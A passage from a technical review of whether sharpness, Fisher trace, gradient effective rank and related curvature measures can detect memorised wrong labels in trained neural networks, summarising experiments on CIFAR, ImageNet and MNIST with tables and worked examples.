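The formula of Liao and colleagues implies the opposite. Wrongly labelled examples have large errors and therefore large gradients, which would make batches differ more and, if the other quantities stay the same, make sharpness settle lower. Neither group tested its formula on wrong labels.

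Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, studied label noise directly in a model they could solve exactly. The network is a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinear steps. It learns a linear rule that maps each input to several outputs, and each target is the right answer plus random noise, which can be larger for some outputs than for others. They measure curvature by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, which is an upper bound on sharpness when no eigenvalue is negative.

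Many settings of the weights compute the same function but have different traces. Earlier theory shows that SGD with a small step size approximately minimises the loss plus a small multiple of the average squared length of the batch gradient. Among solutions with the same loss, SGD therefore drifts to the one where the batch gradients vary least.

A two-layer case with two inputs and two outputs shows why this solution need not be the flattest. Let the task be to copy the inputs, which are independent and have variance 1. The first layer multiplies input i by 1/aᵢ, and the second multiplies the result by aᵢ, so the network copies its inputs whatever a₁ and a₂ are. The trace works out as

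2(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(1/a₁² + 1/a₂²),

and the fluctuation of the gradient, for noise variances v₁ and v₂, is

2(v₁a₁² + v₂a₂²) + (v₁ + v₂)(1/a₁² + 1/a₂²).

If the two variances are equal, the fluctuation is the trace times that variance, so both the fluctuation and the trace are smallest at a₁ = a₂ = 1, where the trace is 8. If v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.01, the fluctuation is smallest at a₁² = 0.71 and a₂² = 7.1, where the trace is 18.7. SGD makes the network less sensitive in the noisier output, but this makes it more sensitive in the other.

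Xu and colleagues prove more generally that SGD ends at the flattest solution only if the noise is the same size in every output and uncorrelated between outputs. Otherwise the trace grows with the imbalance, without limit. For a three-layer network they tested with noise of size 10 in one output and 0.1 in the other, their formula gives a final trace of about 258, compared with 12 when the noise is even. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the sharpening stopped, because the full-batch gradient is zero at every minimum and has no fluctuation to reduce.

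They repeated the comparison on a small transformer with eight outputs, trained to imitate a larger one. One run had noise of size 4 in every output, and the other had size 4 in one output and 0.04 in the rest. Uneven noise made both the trace and the largest eigenvalue rise, as in the simpler models. The uneven run also had far less total noise, which makes no difference in the linear model but could matter in a transformer, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the noise's shape.

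The transformer's curvature rose even though it saw new examples with new noise at every step, and so had no fixed wrong labels to memorise. Label noise can therefore sharpen a network that has memorised nothing, and using sharpness to detect memorisation can give false positives.

In classification, symmetric noise is the closest counterpart to even noise. Human mistakes are uneven because they fall mostly on classes that look alike. The model suggests that human noise would sharpen a network more than symmetric noise, but Xu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the targets and didn't flip any classes. They also suggest that ordinary text produces uneven noise, because a common word like "the" is much easier to predict than a noun. A language model could therefore sharpen on text with no errors in it.

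### The Fisher trace in the first epochs

Curvature very early in training predicts the final result better than one might expect. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2021) tracked the trace of the Fisher information matrix. To compute it, one draws a label for each training input from the network's own predicted probabilities, takes the gradient of the loss on that label with respect to the weights, and averages the gradient's squared length over inputs and drawn labels. With two classes, the Fisher trace equals p(1 − p) times the squared length of the output's gradient, averaged over the inputs, which is the trace of the first part of the Hessian. Computing it requires neither held-out data nor the training labels.

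They trained image classifiers on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different learning rates (step sizes), and also varied the batch size on the two CIFAR datasets. They recorded the trace between epochs 2 and 7, around the time it peaked. Runs with a large early trace ended with lower test accuracy. Small learning rates gave the largest traces.

To test whether the trace causes the harm, they added a penalty on it to the loss. On CIFAR-100 without image augmentation, a VGG-11 network scored 45.9% with the best learning rate and 36.9% with a much smaller one. Adding the penalty at the smaller rate raised the score to 49.9%. The penalty worked much less well when they introduced it late in training.

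They then gave 25% or 50% of the CIFAR-100 training images random labels. The table shows test accuracy at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. Mixup, the comparison method, trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Random labels | Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | VGG-11 | 41.7% | 52.3% | 60.2% |
| 25% | ResNet-52 | 53.3% | 61.6% | 58.3% |
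| 50% | VGG-11 | 30.1% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| 50% | ResNet-52 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 48.0% |

The penalty slowed learning on all examples, but more on the wrongly labelled ones. At the same accuracy on clean training examples, the networks with the penalty had memorised fewer of the random labels. This is probably because a network's predictions are nearly random at the start of training, so the labels drawn from them are mostly wrong. Shrinking the gradients for those labels also shrinks the gradients that real wrong labels produce. A penalty that used uniformly random labels worked about as well, which fits this explanation. A penalty on the gradient with respect to the input, which was the most similar to Poschl's penalty of those tested, did much worse.

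Lowering the curvature early in training reduced memorisation, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But this doesn't show that the early Fisher trace can detect wrong labels, because its correlation with test accuracy comes from runs on the same data with different training settings. A large trace may only mean that the learning rate was too small. All the tests were on images.

Early settings also affect sharpness later in training. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained two networks for 20 epochs, one with a low Fisher trace and one with a high one, then continued training each of them eight times with identical settings. The runs from the high-trace network always ended with a larger trace of the Hessian.

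### What to hold fixed before reading a sharpness curve

Sharpness curves are comparable only if the runs used the same loss. Under squared error the curve tends to rise or stay at the ceiling, while under cross-entropy it usually falls at the end. Leaving the p(1 − p) factor out of the calculation removes the fall, but the remaining rise also appears with ordinary labels.

The step size should stay constant over the stretch in question, or the reader should ignore any rise in sharpness that follows a cut. It helps to draw 2/s, corrected for momentum, on the same plot. Once the sharpness curve reaches that line, it can no longer be used to infer anything about the labels. The line applies to full-batch gradient descent but not to Adam, the optimiser in Poschl's experiment, because Adam rescales the step for each weight.

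Sharpness has no such simple threshold under SGD, so runs must use the same batch size to be comparable. Liao and colleagues point to a different quantity that does settle at 2/s, the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. This quantity is useful for studying stability, but it can't signal memorisation either, because the step size determines where it settles.

A smaller training set tends to give lower sharpness, which makes it harder to tell whether removing suspicious examples has removed wrong labels. If a trainer removes 5,000 such examples, retrains, and finds lower sharpness, the removed labels might have been wrong, or the drop might come from having less data. Removing 5,000 random examples instead would show how much of the drop comes from size alone. Even with all four factors matched, the most informative comparison is a run on the same images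 with correct labels, which someone who needs a detector for wrong labels doesn't have.

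## Finished models compared: do wrong labels leave a sharper solution?

Networks that have memorised wrong labels often end up in sharper solutions than networks trained on correct ones, but the difference isn't reliable and can reverse.

### True labels against random labels

In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained VGG networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, some with the true labels and some with random ones, until the training error was zero. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in training loss when each weight w can move by up to 0.0005 × (|w| + 1).

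Neyshabur and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels were sharper than those trained on true labels at larger sizes, but less sharp at smaller sizes. They write of smaller networks, but their plot covers VGG networks trained on subsets of different sizes, so "size" here probably means the number of training images.

Measures based on the size of the weights did better. Neyshabur and colleagues divided four such measures by the margin, and all four were higher for random labels, by an amount that grew with the number of training images. This makes sense because the network has to store each new random label separately, while new true labels mostly fit a pattern it has already learned.

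They therefore recommend reading sharpness together with weight size. The reason comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the loss of a network whose weights carry random noise. For m training examples, noise of size σ and squared weight length ‖w‖², with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss on new data ≤ training loss + expected sharpness + 4√[(‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ))/m].

Expected sharpness is the average rise in training loss that the noise causes. Suppose ‖w‖² is 100 and noise of size σ = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05. Then ‖w‖²/(2σ²) is 5,000. If noise half that size raises the loss by the same amount, the term is 20,000. It is also 20,000 for a network with weights twice as large and the original σ, so the noise a network tolerates has to be judged relative to the size of its weights. When Neyshabur and colleagues fixed the expected sharpness at 0.05, networks trained on random labels had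 larger weights relative to the noise than networks trained on true labels.

Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary label noise. Each network had to fit the same 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of images with random labels. Test error rose with the number of randomly labelled images. The weight measures followed this rise well. Sharpness alone followed it poorly, but sharpness combined with weight size did better.

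### Raising the noise rate step by step

Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, shuffled from 0 to 100% of the MNIST labels in steps of ten percentage points. They trained fully connected networks for 3,000 epochs and a small convolutional network for 1,000. Two curvature measures, both designed to be unaffected by the scaling of the layers, rose with the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy). The evidence is a plot without a correlation coefficient.

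Bisla, Wang and Choromanska (2022) compared ten measures of sharpness in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima*, using ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at ten levels of symmetric label noise, with five random seeds each. They preferred the average training loss after adding random noise of size 0.01 to the weights, which I will call the noise-averaged loss. It ranked second among the ten at tracking the generalisation gap across noise levels.

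A noise sweep is a weak test because, if every network memorises its labels, the generalisation gap widens with the noise rate. Anything else that rises with the noise rate will then correlate with the gap, including the number of epochs needed to fit the training set. Bisla and colleagues trained every network in this sweep for 350 epochs, whatever the noise rate, so the networks with noisier labels may have finished with a higher training loss and smaller margins, which would raise the curvature through the factor p(1 − p).

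In their harder test, they trained 2,916 ResNet18 networks on correct labels with different settings, each to a training loss of about 0.01, and ranked them by sharpness and by generalisation gap. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of networks, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

| Measure | Varying batch size | Varying learning rate | Varying width | All networks |
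|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness (largest eigenvalue) | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Noise-averaged loss | 1.00 | 0.87 | −0.76 | 0.61 |

An overall correlation of 0.42 means that sharpness ordered about 71% of pairs correctly. It ordered them almost perfectly when only the batch size changed, and no better than chance when only the width changed. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) also reports that sharpness-based measures did relatively well, while many measures based on weight size did badly. This ranking is the reverse of the one in the random-label experiments, so a measure that separates networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels may be useless for comparing training settings.

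### The same function with a hundred times the curvature

Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that sharpness depends on which weights a network uses to compute a given function. For example, if a network's output is a × relu(bx), where relu(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise, multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every x. The table shows how this changes the curvature at x = 1, with a label of 1 and the loss ½(output − label)².

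| Quantity | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature in a, which is b² | 1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature in b, which is a² | 1 | 100 |
| Sharpness, which is a² + b² | 2 | 100.01 |
| Curvature in b, times b² | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum sharpness | 2 | 2 |

With a factor of 1,000 instead of 10, the curvature in b would grow a millionfold, so no threshold on raw sharpness can separate good networks from bad ones.

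The last two rows show two sharpness measures that correct for rescaling. Adaptive sharpness changes each weight in proportion to its size, which amounts to multiplying each curvature by the square of the weight. Ibayashi and colleagues instead use the smallest Hessian trace that any rescaling of the layers can give. For D layers with traces T₁ to T_D, this minimum is D × (T₁ × … × T_D)^(1/D). For the rescaled network, it is 2 × √(0.01 × 100) = 2.

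Dinh's argument proves that sharp copies of good networks exist, but training may rarely find them. Two networks trained in the same way probably have similarly scaled layers. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, found that even the plain length of the weight vector can be informative after training by SGD with weight decay, and suggested that weight decay keeps the layers balanced. Dinh's argument therefore undermines a single sharpness value much more than a comparison between matched runs.

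### Rescaling-proof measures across modern models

Removing the scaling problem didn't make sharpness a good guide to test error. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) measured the largest rise in loss when each weight can move by a small fraction of its own size, typically 0.2%. It repeated the measurements with the outputs rescaled to a standard spread, because cross-entropy sharpness otherwise shrinks as the margins grow.

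| Networks | Number | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP image models, trained further on ImageNet | 72 | No useful prediction |
| BERT language models, trained further on sentence pairs | 50 | Correlation of at most 0.04 |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 200 trained | Correlations of 0.30 and −0.36 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 200 trained | As low as −0.68 |

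The two CIFAR-10 groups included only networks with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same image augmentation, sharper networks had higher test error. This relation did not hold between groups with different augmentation. Sharpness correlated more consistently with the learning rate than with test error, much as ordinary sharpness does at the edge of stability.

Andriushchenko and colleagues left out comparisons between noise rates because changing the labels changes the loss surface, so their results don't contradict the finding that wrong labels can raise sharpness. They found that many other things also change sharpness, and that these often have nothing to do with accuracy.

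They also worked out a simple model in which different versions of adaptive sharpness disagree. The model multiplies pairs of weights to get the coefficients of a linear rule. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. Both are 3 for the coefficients (3, 0, 0), but for (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) the average-case sharpness is 4.5 and the worst-case sharpness is 1.5. The first rule is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. Which rule does better on new data depends on whether the true pattern uses one input or all three.

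### Tight boundaries without wrong labels

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, varied the gap between two classes in artificial datasets. When the gap was narrower, networks ended up sharper, even when they classified new data perfectly, and took more training to learn the boundary.

A model with one input shows why. Let the output be z = wx − c, with the boundary at x = 1. If z must rise from −5 to 5 across a gap of width d between the classes, then w = 10/d. Increasing w by 1% moves the output at the boundary by 0.1/d, which is 0.1 for a gap of 1 and 1 for a gap of 0.1.

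A network's output must change steeply to fit a wrong label among correctly labelled neighbours, as it must to fit a fine but genuine distinction. Sharpness could therefore rise in the same way in both cases.

Mason-Williams and colleagues then trained ResNet, VGG and vision transformer networks on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet. Weight decay, image augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation often led to sharper solutions than plain training, even by measures that rescaling the weights does not affect, and these networks were often more accurate and better calibrated. Among networks trained without these methods, flatter ones had smaller generalisation gaps, but this did not hold among those trained with augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation. Anyone comparing two networks therefore needs to know how each was trained before judging the sharper one worse.

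### Whether good networks have to be flat

The best reply to these objections uses relative flatness, a measure Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021. It is the curvature in a single layer, usually the last, scaled by the size of that layer's weights. In the two-weight network it would be a² times the curvature in a, and this product is 1 both before and after rescaling. Despite the name, a low value means a flat solution.

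*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) tested it with grokking, training a two-layer transformer for a million steps on half the examples of a modular arithmetic task. The measure stayed high while the network only memorised, then dropped sharply when test accuracy began to rise.

Han and colleagues also added a penalty that pushed networks away from flat solutions. This delayed good performance on new data in ResNets on CIFAR-10, vision transformers on ImageNet and several language models. An intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but the penalty only delayed good performance and didn't prevent it, and it may have slowed learning in other ways. They call relative flatness "potentially necessary".

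Their theory also requires that the training examples represent the data well and that nearby examples share a label. Wrong labels break the second condition around the examples the network memorises, so the theory gives little reason to expect the measure to detect them.

A flat network can generalise badly, even if every network that generalises well is flat. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) prove this in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, for a task whose inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and whose label is the product of the first two. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. A two-layer network with one hidden unit for each training example can memorise the training set, fail on every new input, and be as flat as any network that fits the training data. Another equally flat network makes no mistakes.

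A short calculation extends this to wrong labels. Suppose one hidden unit responds to an example, with value r and output weight a. To fit a label of 1 or −1, the product ar must have size 1. The squared length of the output's gradient is r² + a²(d + 1), where the 1 comes from the unit's bias, an adjustable constant added to its input. Its minimum is 2√(d + 1), and spreading the response over several units can't reduce it. With the loss (output − label)², the minimum trace is therefore 4√(d + 1), or about 22 for d = 30.

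The sign of the label doesn't appear in this result, so in this model the flattest network that fits wrong labels is exactly as flat as the flattest one that fits the true labels. If the network has no biases, however, Wen and colleagues prove that all the flattest solutions do well on new data once there are enough examples.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation as evidence

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) resists wrong labels, but this does not show that memorisation needs sharp solutions, because the robustness need not come from a flat final solution. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* attributes the benefit in neural networks to how SAM changes the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. SAM also gives clean examples a larger share of the gradient, but removing that effect caused no visible loss of performance. Accuracy also peaks partway through training,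 before the network has reached any final solution.

Other results show that flatness alone does not explain why sharpness-aware minimisation works. Wen and colleagues studied a network with a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden values for each input. Some of the network's flattest solutions fail on new data, but the method found one that succeeded.

Bisla and colleagues compared it with ordinary SGD and with their own method, which looks for flat regions by averaging gradients over random changes to the weights. The table shows results for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels and no augmentation. The Hessian's size is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, and each measure is relative to the largest value among the networks compared.

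| Training method | Size of the Hessian | Noise-averaged loss | Error on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 0.18 | 1.00 | 38.3% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.09 | 0.52 | 36.2% |
| Bisla and colleagues' method | 1.00 | 0.90 | 30.0% |

The most accurate network had by far the largest Hessian, more than five times that of the network trained with ordinary SGD, although its training method was designed to find flat solutions. Cheng and colleagues argue that, in general, penalising a quantity during training can be useful even if that quantity doesn't explain why some finished networks do better than others.

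### Measuring a wider neighbourhood

Cheng and colleagues partly defend sharpness. They paired each sharpness measure with a complexity measure, such as the length of the weight vector, and looked at pairs of networks in which one was lower on both. They counted how often that network had the larger gap between test loss and training loss. For ResNet18 networks without batch normalisation, this happened in 49.5% of pairs when they measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which is no better than guessing. It happened in only 3.4% when they measured how much the loss rose after random changes of about half of each weight's size.

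This suggests that the curvature at a single point captures too small a neighbourhood. The improvement didn't extend to one design, a wide ResNet without batch normalisation, for which no pair of measures got below 27.7%. The most dependable complexity measure was the overall size of the network's outputs, but this may partly reflect the use of test loss rather than test error. Larger outputs make mistakes more confident, which raises the test loss even if the number of mistakes stays the same. All these networks were trained on ordinary labels, so nobody yet knows whether the wider measurement would separate memorised wrong labels from correct ones.

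### One sharpness value with nothing to compare it to

The sharpness of a finished network measures how sensitive its training loss is to small changes in its weights. A sharpness of 200 doesn't show whether the network was trained on wrong labels, because a step size of 0.01, a larger training set, classes that are hard to tell apart, or layers with unevenly scaled weights could each produce it. A measure that is unaffected by rescaling the layers rules out only the last of these explanations.

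A trainer without clean labels can still get a reference by training the same network in the same way on the same images with randomly shuffled labels. If the original network were about as sharp as this one, it might be storing its labels one by one. Both networks would need to reach a similar training loss, or differences in their margins could outweigh any effect of the labels on sharpness. The comparison can also mislead because, in the small-size results of Neyshabur and colleagues, the networks with random labels were flatter. In that situation, a trainer looking for an unusually sharp network would miss even entirely random labels.

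## CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong: the spread of the gradients

Sharpness measures the curvature of the training loss only in the direction where it is greatest, but each memorised example may pull the weights in its own direction. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, measured how many directions those pulls cover. They trained image classifiers with half the labels wrong and found that the number of directions grew, peaked and then fell. Their measure needs the training images and their given labels, but no held-out data.

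### One gradient for each training example

The last layer of a classifier turns a list of features, which the earlier layers compute from the image, into one score per class. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the last layer's weights is

gradient = (predicted probabilities − label) × features.

The label here is a list with 1 for the given class and 0 for the others. Every entry of the first list multiplies every entry of the second. An extra feature that always equals 1 covers the biases.

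Suppose the classes are cat, dog and bird. For a picture of a cat, the network predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and its features are (2, 1). If the label is "cat", the error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the gradient for the weight from the first feature to "cat" is −0.3 × 2 = −0.6. If the label is "bird", the error is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). The full gradient for the label "bird" is about three times as long as the one for "cat" and points in a different direction. In the ResNet18 that Bathula and Joshi used, each gradient has 10 × 513 = 5,130 entries.

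They subtract the average gradient from each example's gradient, multiply the result by its own transpose, and add up these products over the examples. The eigenvalues of this scatter matrix measure how much the gradients vary along each principal direction. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the effective rank is

exp(−sum of p log p).

The effective rank is 1.38 if two directions account for 0.9 and 0.1 of the variation in the gradients, and 2 if they account for equal shares. Multiplying every gradient by the same number does not change the effective rank. The scatter matrix is closely related to the Fisher matrix whose trace early in training predicted final accuracy, but it uses the given labels instead of labels drawn from the network's predictions.

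### How wrong labels add directions

Extra variation raises the effective rank only if it goes into a direction whose share of the variation is below 1 divided by the current rank. For two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the rank is 1.38 and the limit is 0.72. Adding variation worth 0.1 to the strong direction lowers the rank to 1.36, adding it to the weak direction raises the rank to 1.61, and adding it to a third, unused direction raises the rank to 1.82. Bathula and Joshi prove that a small amount of variation from wrong labels raises the rank if some of it falls in unused directions, or if it falls mostly in weak ones.

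Wrong labels tend to spread the gradients out. Correctly labelled pictures of cats all push the network towards one answer, but those mislabelled by symmetric noise push it towards nine others.

Which of the two routes matters depends on the network. At the peak, essentially none of the wrong-label variation in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 lay outside the directions that correctly labelled examples already covered. The share outside these directions was 8% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and 59% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is partly due to the sample size, because each gradient there has 51,300 entries and the roughly 1,000 correctly labelled images in the check can cover at most about 1,000 directions.

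### The rise and the collapse

In their main experiments, Bathula and Joshi trained on 20,000 images, half of them with symmetric label noise, for 100 epochs, or 200 for a vision transformer. Every five epochs they computed the effective rank on a fixed sample of 4,096 training images (2,048 for CIFAR-100). In all four combinations of network and dataset, the rank rose and then fell. It peaked at about epoch 52 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 66 for the small convolutional network, 101 for the vision transformer, and 24 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

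They interpret the rise in rank as the network starting to fit wrong labels and the fall as the result of having fitted them. Fitting a label shrinks that example's gradient, but shrinking all the gradients equally would not change the rank. The fall therefore means that the remaining variation has concentrated in fewer directions.

They then varied the noise rate, with three ResNet18 runs at each level. The last column of the table, added here, gives the effective rank of an idealised network that has learned the ten classes perfectly and memorised nothing.

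| Noise rate | Measured peak effective rank | Idealised network, nothing memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.9 | undefined (all gradients are zero) |
| 20% | 62.7 | 57 |
| 30% | 70.4 | 60 |
| 40% | 79.0 | 65 |
| 50% | 87.9 | 70 |
| 60% | 97.1 | 76 |

The idealised network computes the same features for every image of a class, and the feature vectors of different classes have equal length and are at right angles to each other. It makes the best possible prediction under symmetric noise, giving the true class a probability of 0.5 when the noise is 50%. The scatter matrix then has nine directions per class. At this noise level, one of the nine accounts for 5/13 of the class's variation and the other eight for 1/13 each, so the effective rank is 7 per class and 70 across the ten classes.

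An untrained network computes nearly the same features for every image, so its gradients differ only through the labels, and ten equally common labels give an effective rank of about 9. Most of the rise from 9 to 88 could therefore happen while the network learns to tell the classes apart, before it memorises any wrong labels. The measured peaks exceed the idealised values, but the excess isn't necessarily due to memorisation, because features that vary within a class would also raise the rank. Plotting the rank against the memorised fraction at each epoch, as Baygorrea and Gomes did for their signals, would show how much of the rise comes from memorisation.

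Completely random labels remove this ambiguity because the network has no true pattern to learn. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) ran this test on CIFAR-10 with a different measure, which compares the direction of each example's gradient with the direction of the weights. The measure rose sharply when memorisation began and then decayed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the weight matrices in the inner layers of a fully connected network had low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones.

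### The examples that raise the rank most

Bathula and Joshi also asked which examples produce the high rank. At the peak they removed one example at a time from a sample of 2,048, recomputed the effective rank, and measured the drop. Then they counted the wrong labels among the 100 examples whose removal lowered the rank most. About half of the sample had wrong labels, so random selection would give about 50. The table shows averages over five runs. The last column is the probability that removing an example with a wrong label lowers the rank more than removing one with a correct label.

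| Network and dataset | Wrong labels among the top 100 | Wrong label scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 68% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 68% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 92.2% | 81% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 69.2% | 60% |

The two columns differ so much because the top 100 are an extreme group. Nearly all of them have wrong labels, but most wrongly labelled examples fall outside this group, and their scores overlap heavily with those of correctly labelled examples.

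Difficult images with correct labels also have large gradients, so they might have produced the same result. To test this, Bathula and Joshi compared three groups of images in ResNet18 runs on CIFAR-10: correctly labelled images with high loss, other correctly labelled images, and wrongly labelled images whose given labels the network had already fitted. Removing a fitted wrongly labelled image lowered the rank by 0.075 on average, compared with 0.005 for an ordinary correct image. Removing a difficult correct image slightly raised it. Fitted wrongly labelled images made up 96% of the top 100, and difficult correct images less than 1%. Bathula and Joshi acknowledge that high loss is an imperfect measure of difficulty, but the control rules out the simplest alternative explanation.

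As in the MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes, the ordinary loss was better than the rank score at finding individual wrong labels. In single runs at the peak, the loss ranked a wrong label above a correct one 84% of the time for the small convolutional network, against 64% for the rank score. The figures were 74% and 62% for the vision transformer, and 87% and 75% on CIFAR-100. In the tests of Garg and colleagues, input curvature also separated wrong labels better than the rank score did here, though only at noise rates up to 10%.

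### Human mistakes and a head start of 29 epochs

Symmetric noise is the most favourable case for this measure because it spreads the wrong labels for each class over the other nine classes. Bathula and Joshi therefore repeated the ResNet18 experiment on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators, using a label set that is about 40% wrong. The rank again rose and fell. Of the 100 highest-scoring examples, 94.4% were mislabelled, but over the whole sample a mislabelled example scored higher than a correctly labelled one only 61% of the time.

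The peak averaged 59.4, lower than the 62.7 with 20% symmetric noise and far below the 79.0 with 40%. The height of the peak is therefore not enough to estimate the noise rate without knowing what kind of mistakes the labels contain. The peak is probably lower here because human mistakes fall mostly on similar classes, so their gradients point in fewer directions. In the idealised network, pair-flip noise leaves only one direction per class, and the effective rank is 10 at any noise rate. Bathula and Joshi leave such noise to future work.

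On CIFAR-10N, the rise in rank began 29 epochs before overfitting on average, with a standard deviation of 13 over five runs. In the symmetric-noise runs the average head start was between 28 and 43 epochs. These figures depend on two definitions:

- **Rank onset** is the first measured epoch at which the rank has covered 20% of its largest rise over the whole run.
- **Overfitting onset** is the first measured epoch at which test accuracy, scored against correct labels, is at least 3 points below its earlier best.

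Rank onset can't serve as a live alarm. If the rank starts at 10 and peaks at 90, onset is when it reaches 26, but someone watching the run at that point doesn't know the peak will be 90. Any curve that rises has an onset by this definition, so a run with correct labels would trigger the alarm too.

Defining overfitting as a 3-point fall in test accuracy also lengthens the head start, because the fall takes time. The best moment to stop comes before the overfitting onset, possibly many epochs before. If the early rise in rank comes from learning the classes, stopping when the rise begins would end training while the network was still improving.

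Changing the cut-offs made little difference for the convolutional networks, whose average head start stayed between 21 and 40 epochs. The vision transformer's head start averaged 6 epochs, ranging from 22 epochs ahead to 7 behind. Bathula and Joshi describe the rank as a signature of memorisation but don't claim that it works as a stopping rule or a general detector of wrong labels.

### Why the largest eigenvalue can miss a memorised example

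Effective rank counts weak directions, which sharpness ignores. This matters because memorisation may also lie in the weak directions of the weight curvature. The training loss is an average over N examples, so its Hessian is the average of the examples' Hessians. Suppose that fitting one wrong label gives the loss on that example a curvature of 1,000 along one particular combination of weights, and that no other example's loss responds to that combination. Averaged over 50,000 examples, the curvature in that direction is 1,000 / 50,000 = 0.02. A direction in which every example has a curvature of 10 still has a curvature of 10 in the average.

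Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, make this argument for the Fisher matrix. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use the same argument to explain how individual memorised examples can have high curvature while memorisation as a whole occupies directions of low curvature. They write that the private directions largely cancel in the average, but averaging can only dilute them, because each example's contribution to the Fisher matrix is zero or positive in every direction.

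*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) attributes the largest eigenvalues instead to the average gradients of whole classes, which produce about one large eigenvalue per class. In a trained ResNet-50, *Hessian Surgery* (2026) found eight outlying eigenvalues between 20.5 and 828.6, while the median of the rest was 0.0134. When the loss is averaged over 50,000 examples, a single example would need a curvature of more than a million on its own to match even the smallest outlier.

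The argument weakens when memorised examples have high curvature in the same direction. If a tenth of the training set has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and the rest has none, the average curvature in that direction is 100, however large the training set is. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) argues that groups of unusual examples with opposing effects on the network drive progressive sharpening.

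*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) trained a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise and found that in every layer the average gradient of the wrongly labelled images pointed almost opposite to that of the correctly labelled ones. The two averages must point in nearly opposite directions once training has made the groups' gradients nearly cancel. The result still means that the gradients of wrongly labelled images share a component, in addition to any that are particular to each image.

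### Removing the low-curvature directions

Merullo and colleagues tested the argument by deleting low-curvature directions from trained networks and checking what the networks lost. They used K-FAC, which approximates a layer's Fisher matrix using two smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary, and the other describes how the gradients at its output vary. Each direction in the weights pairs an eigenvector of the first matrix with an eigenvector of the second, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.

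For example, if the input eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and the gradient eigenvalues are 3 and 0.5, the four directions have curvatures 12, 3, 2 and 0.5, for a total of 17.5. To keep 60% of it, Merullo and colleagues would take directions from the largest down until the sum passed 10.5. The first direction is enough, so they would delete the other three. Like the Fisher trace, the calculation needs inputs but no labels.

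In one test, they trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels replaced at random, then edited its first and last blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature. For comparison, they also deleted the directions with the smallest singular values in the weights, without using curvature.

| Network | Wrong labels still predicted | True labels recovered for those images | Validation accuracy |
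|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Low-curvature directions deleted | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Smallest singular values deleted | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

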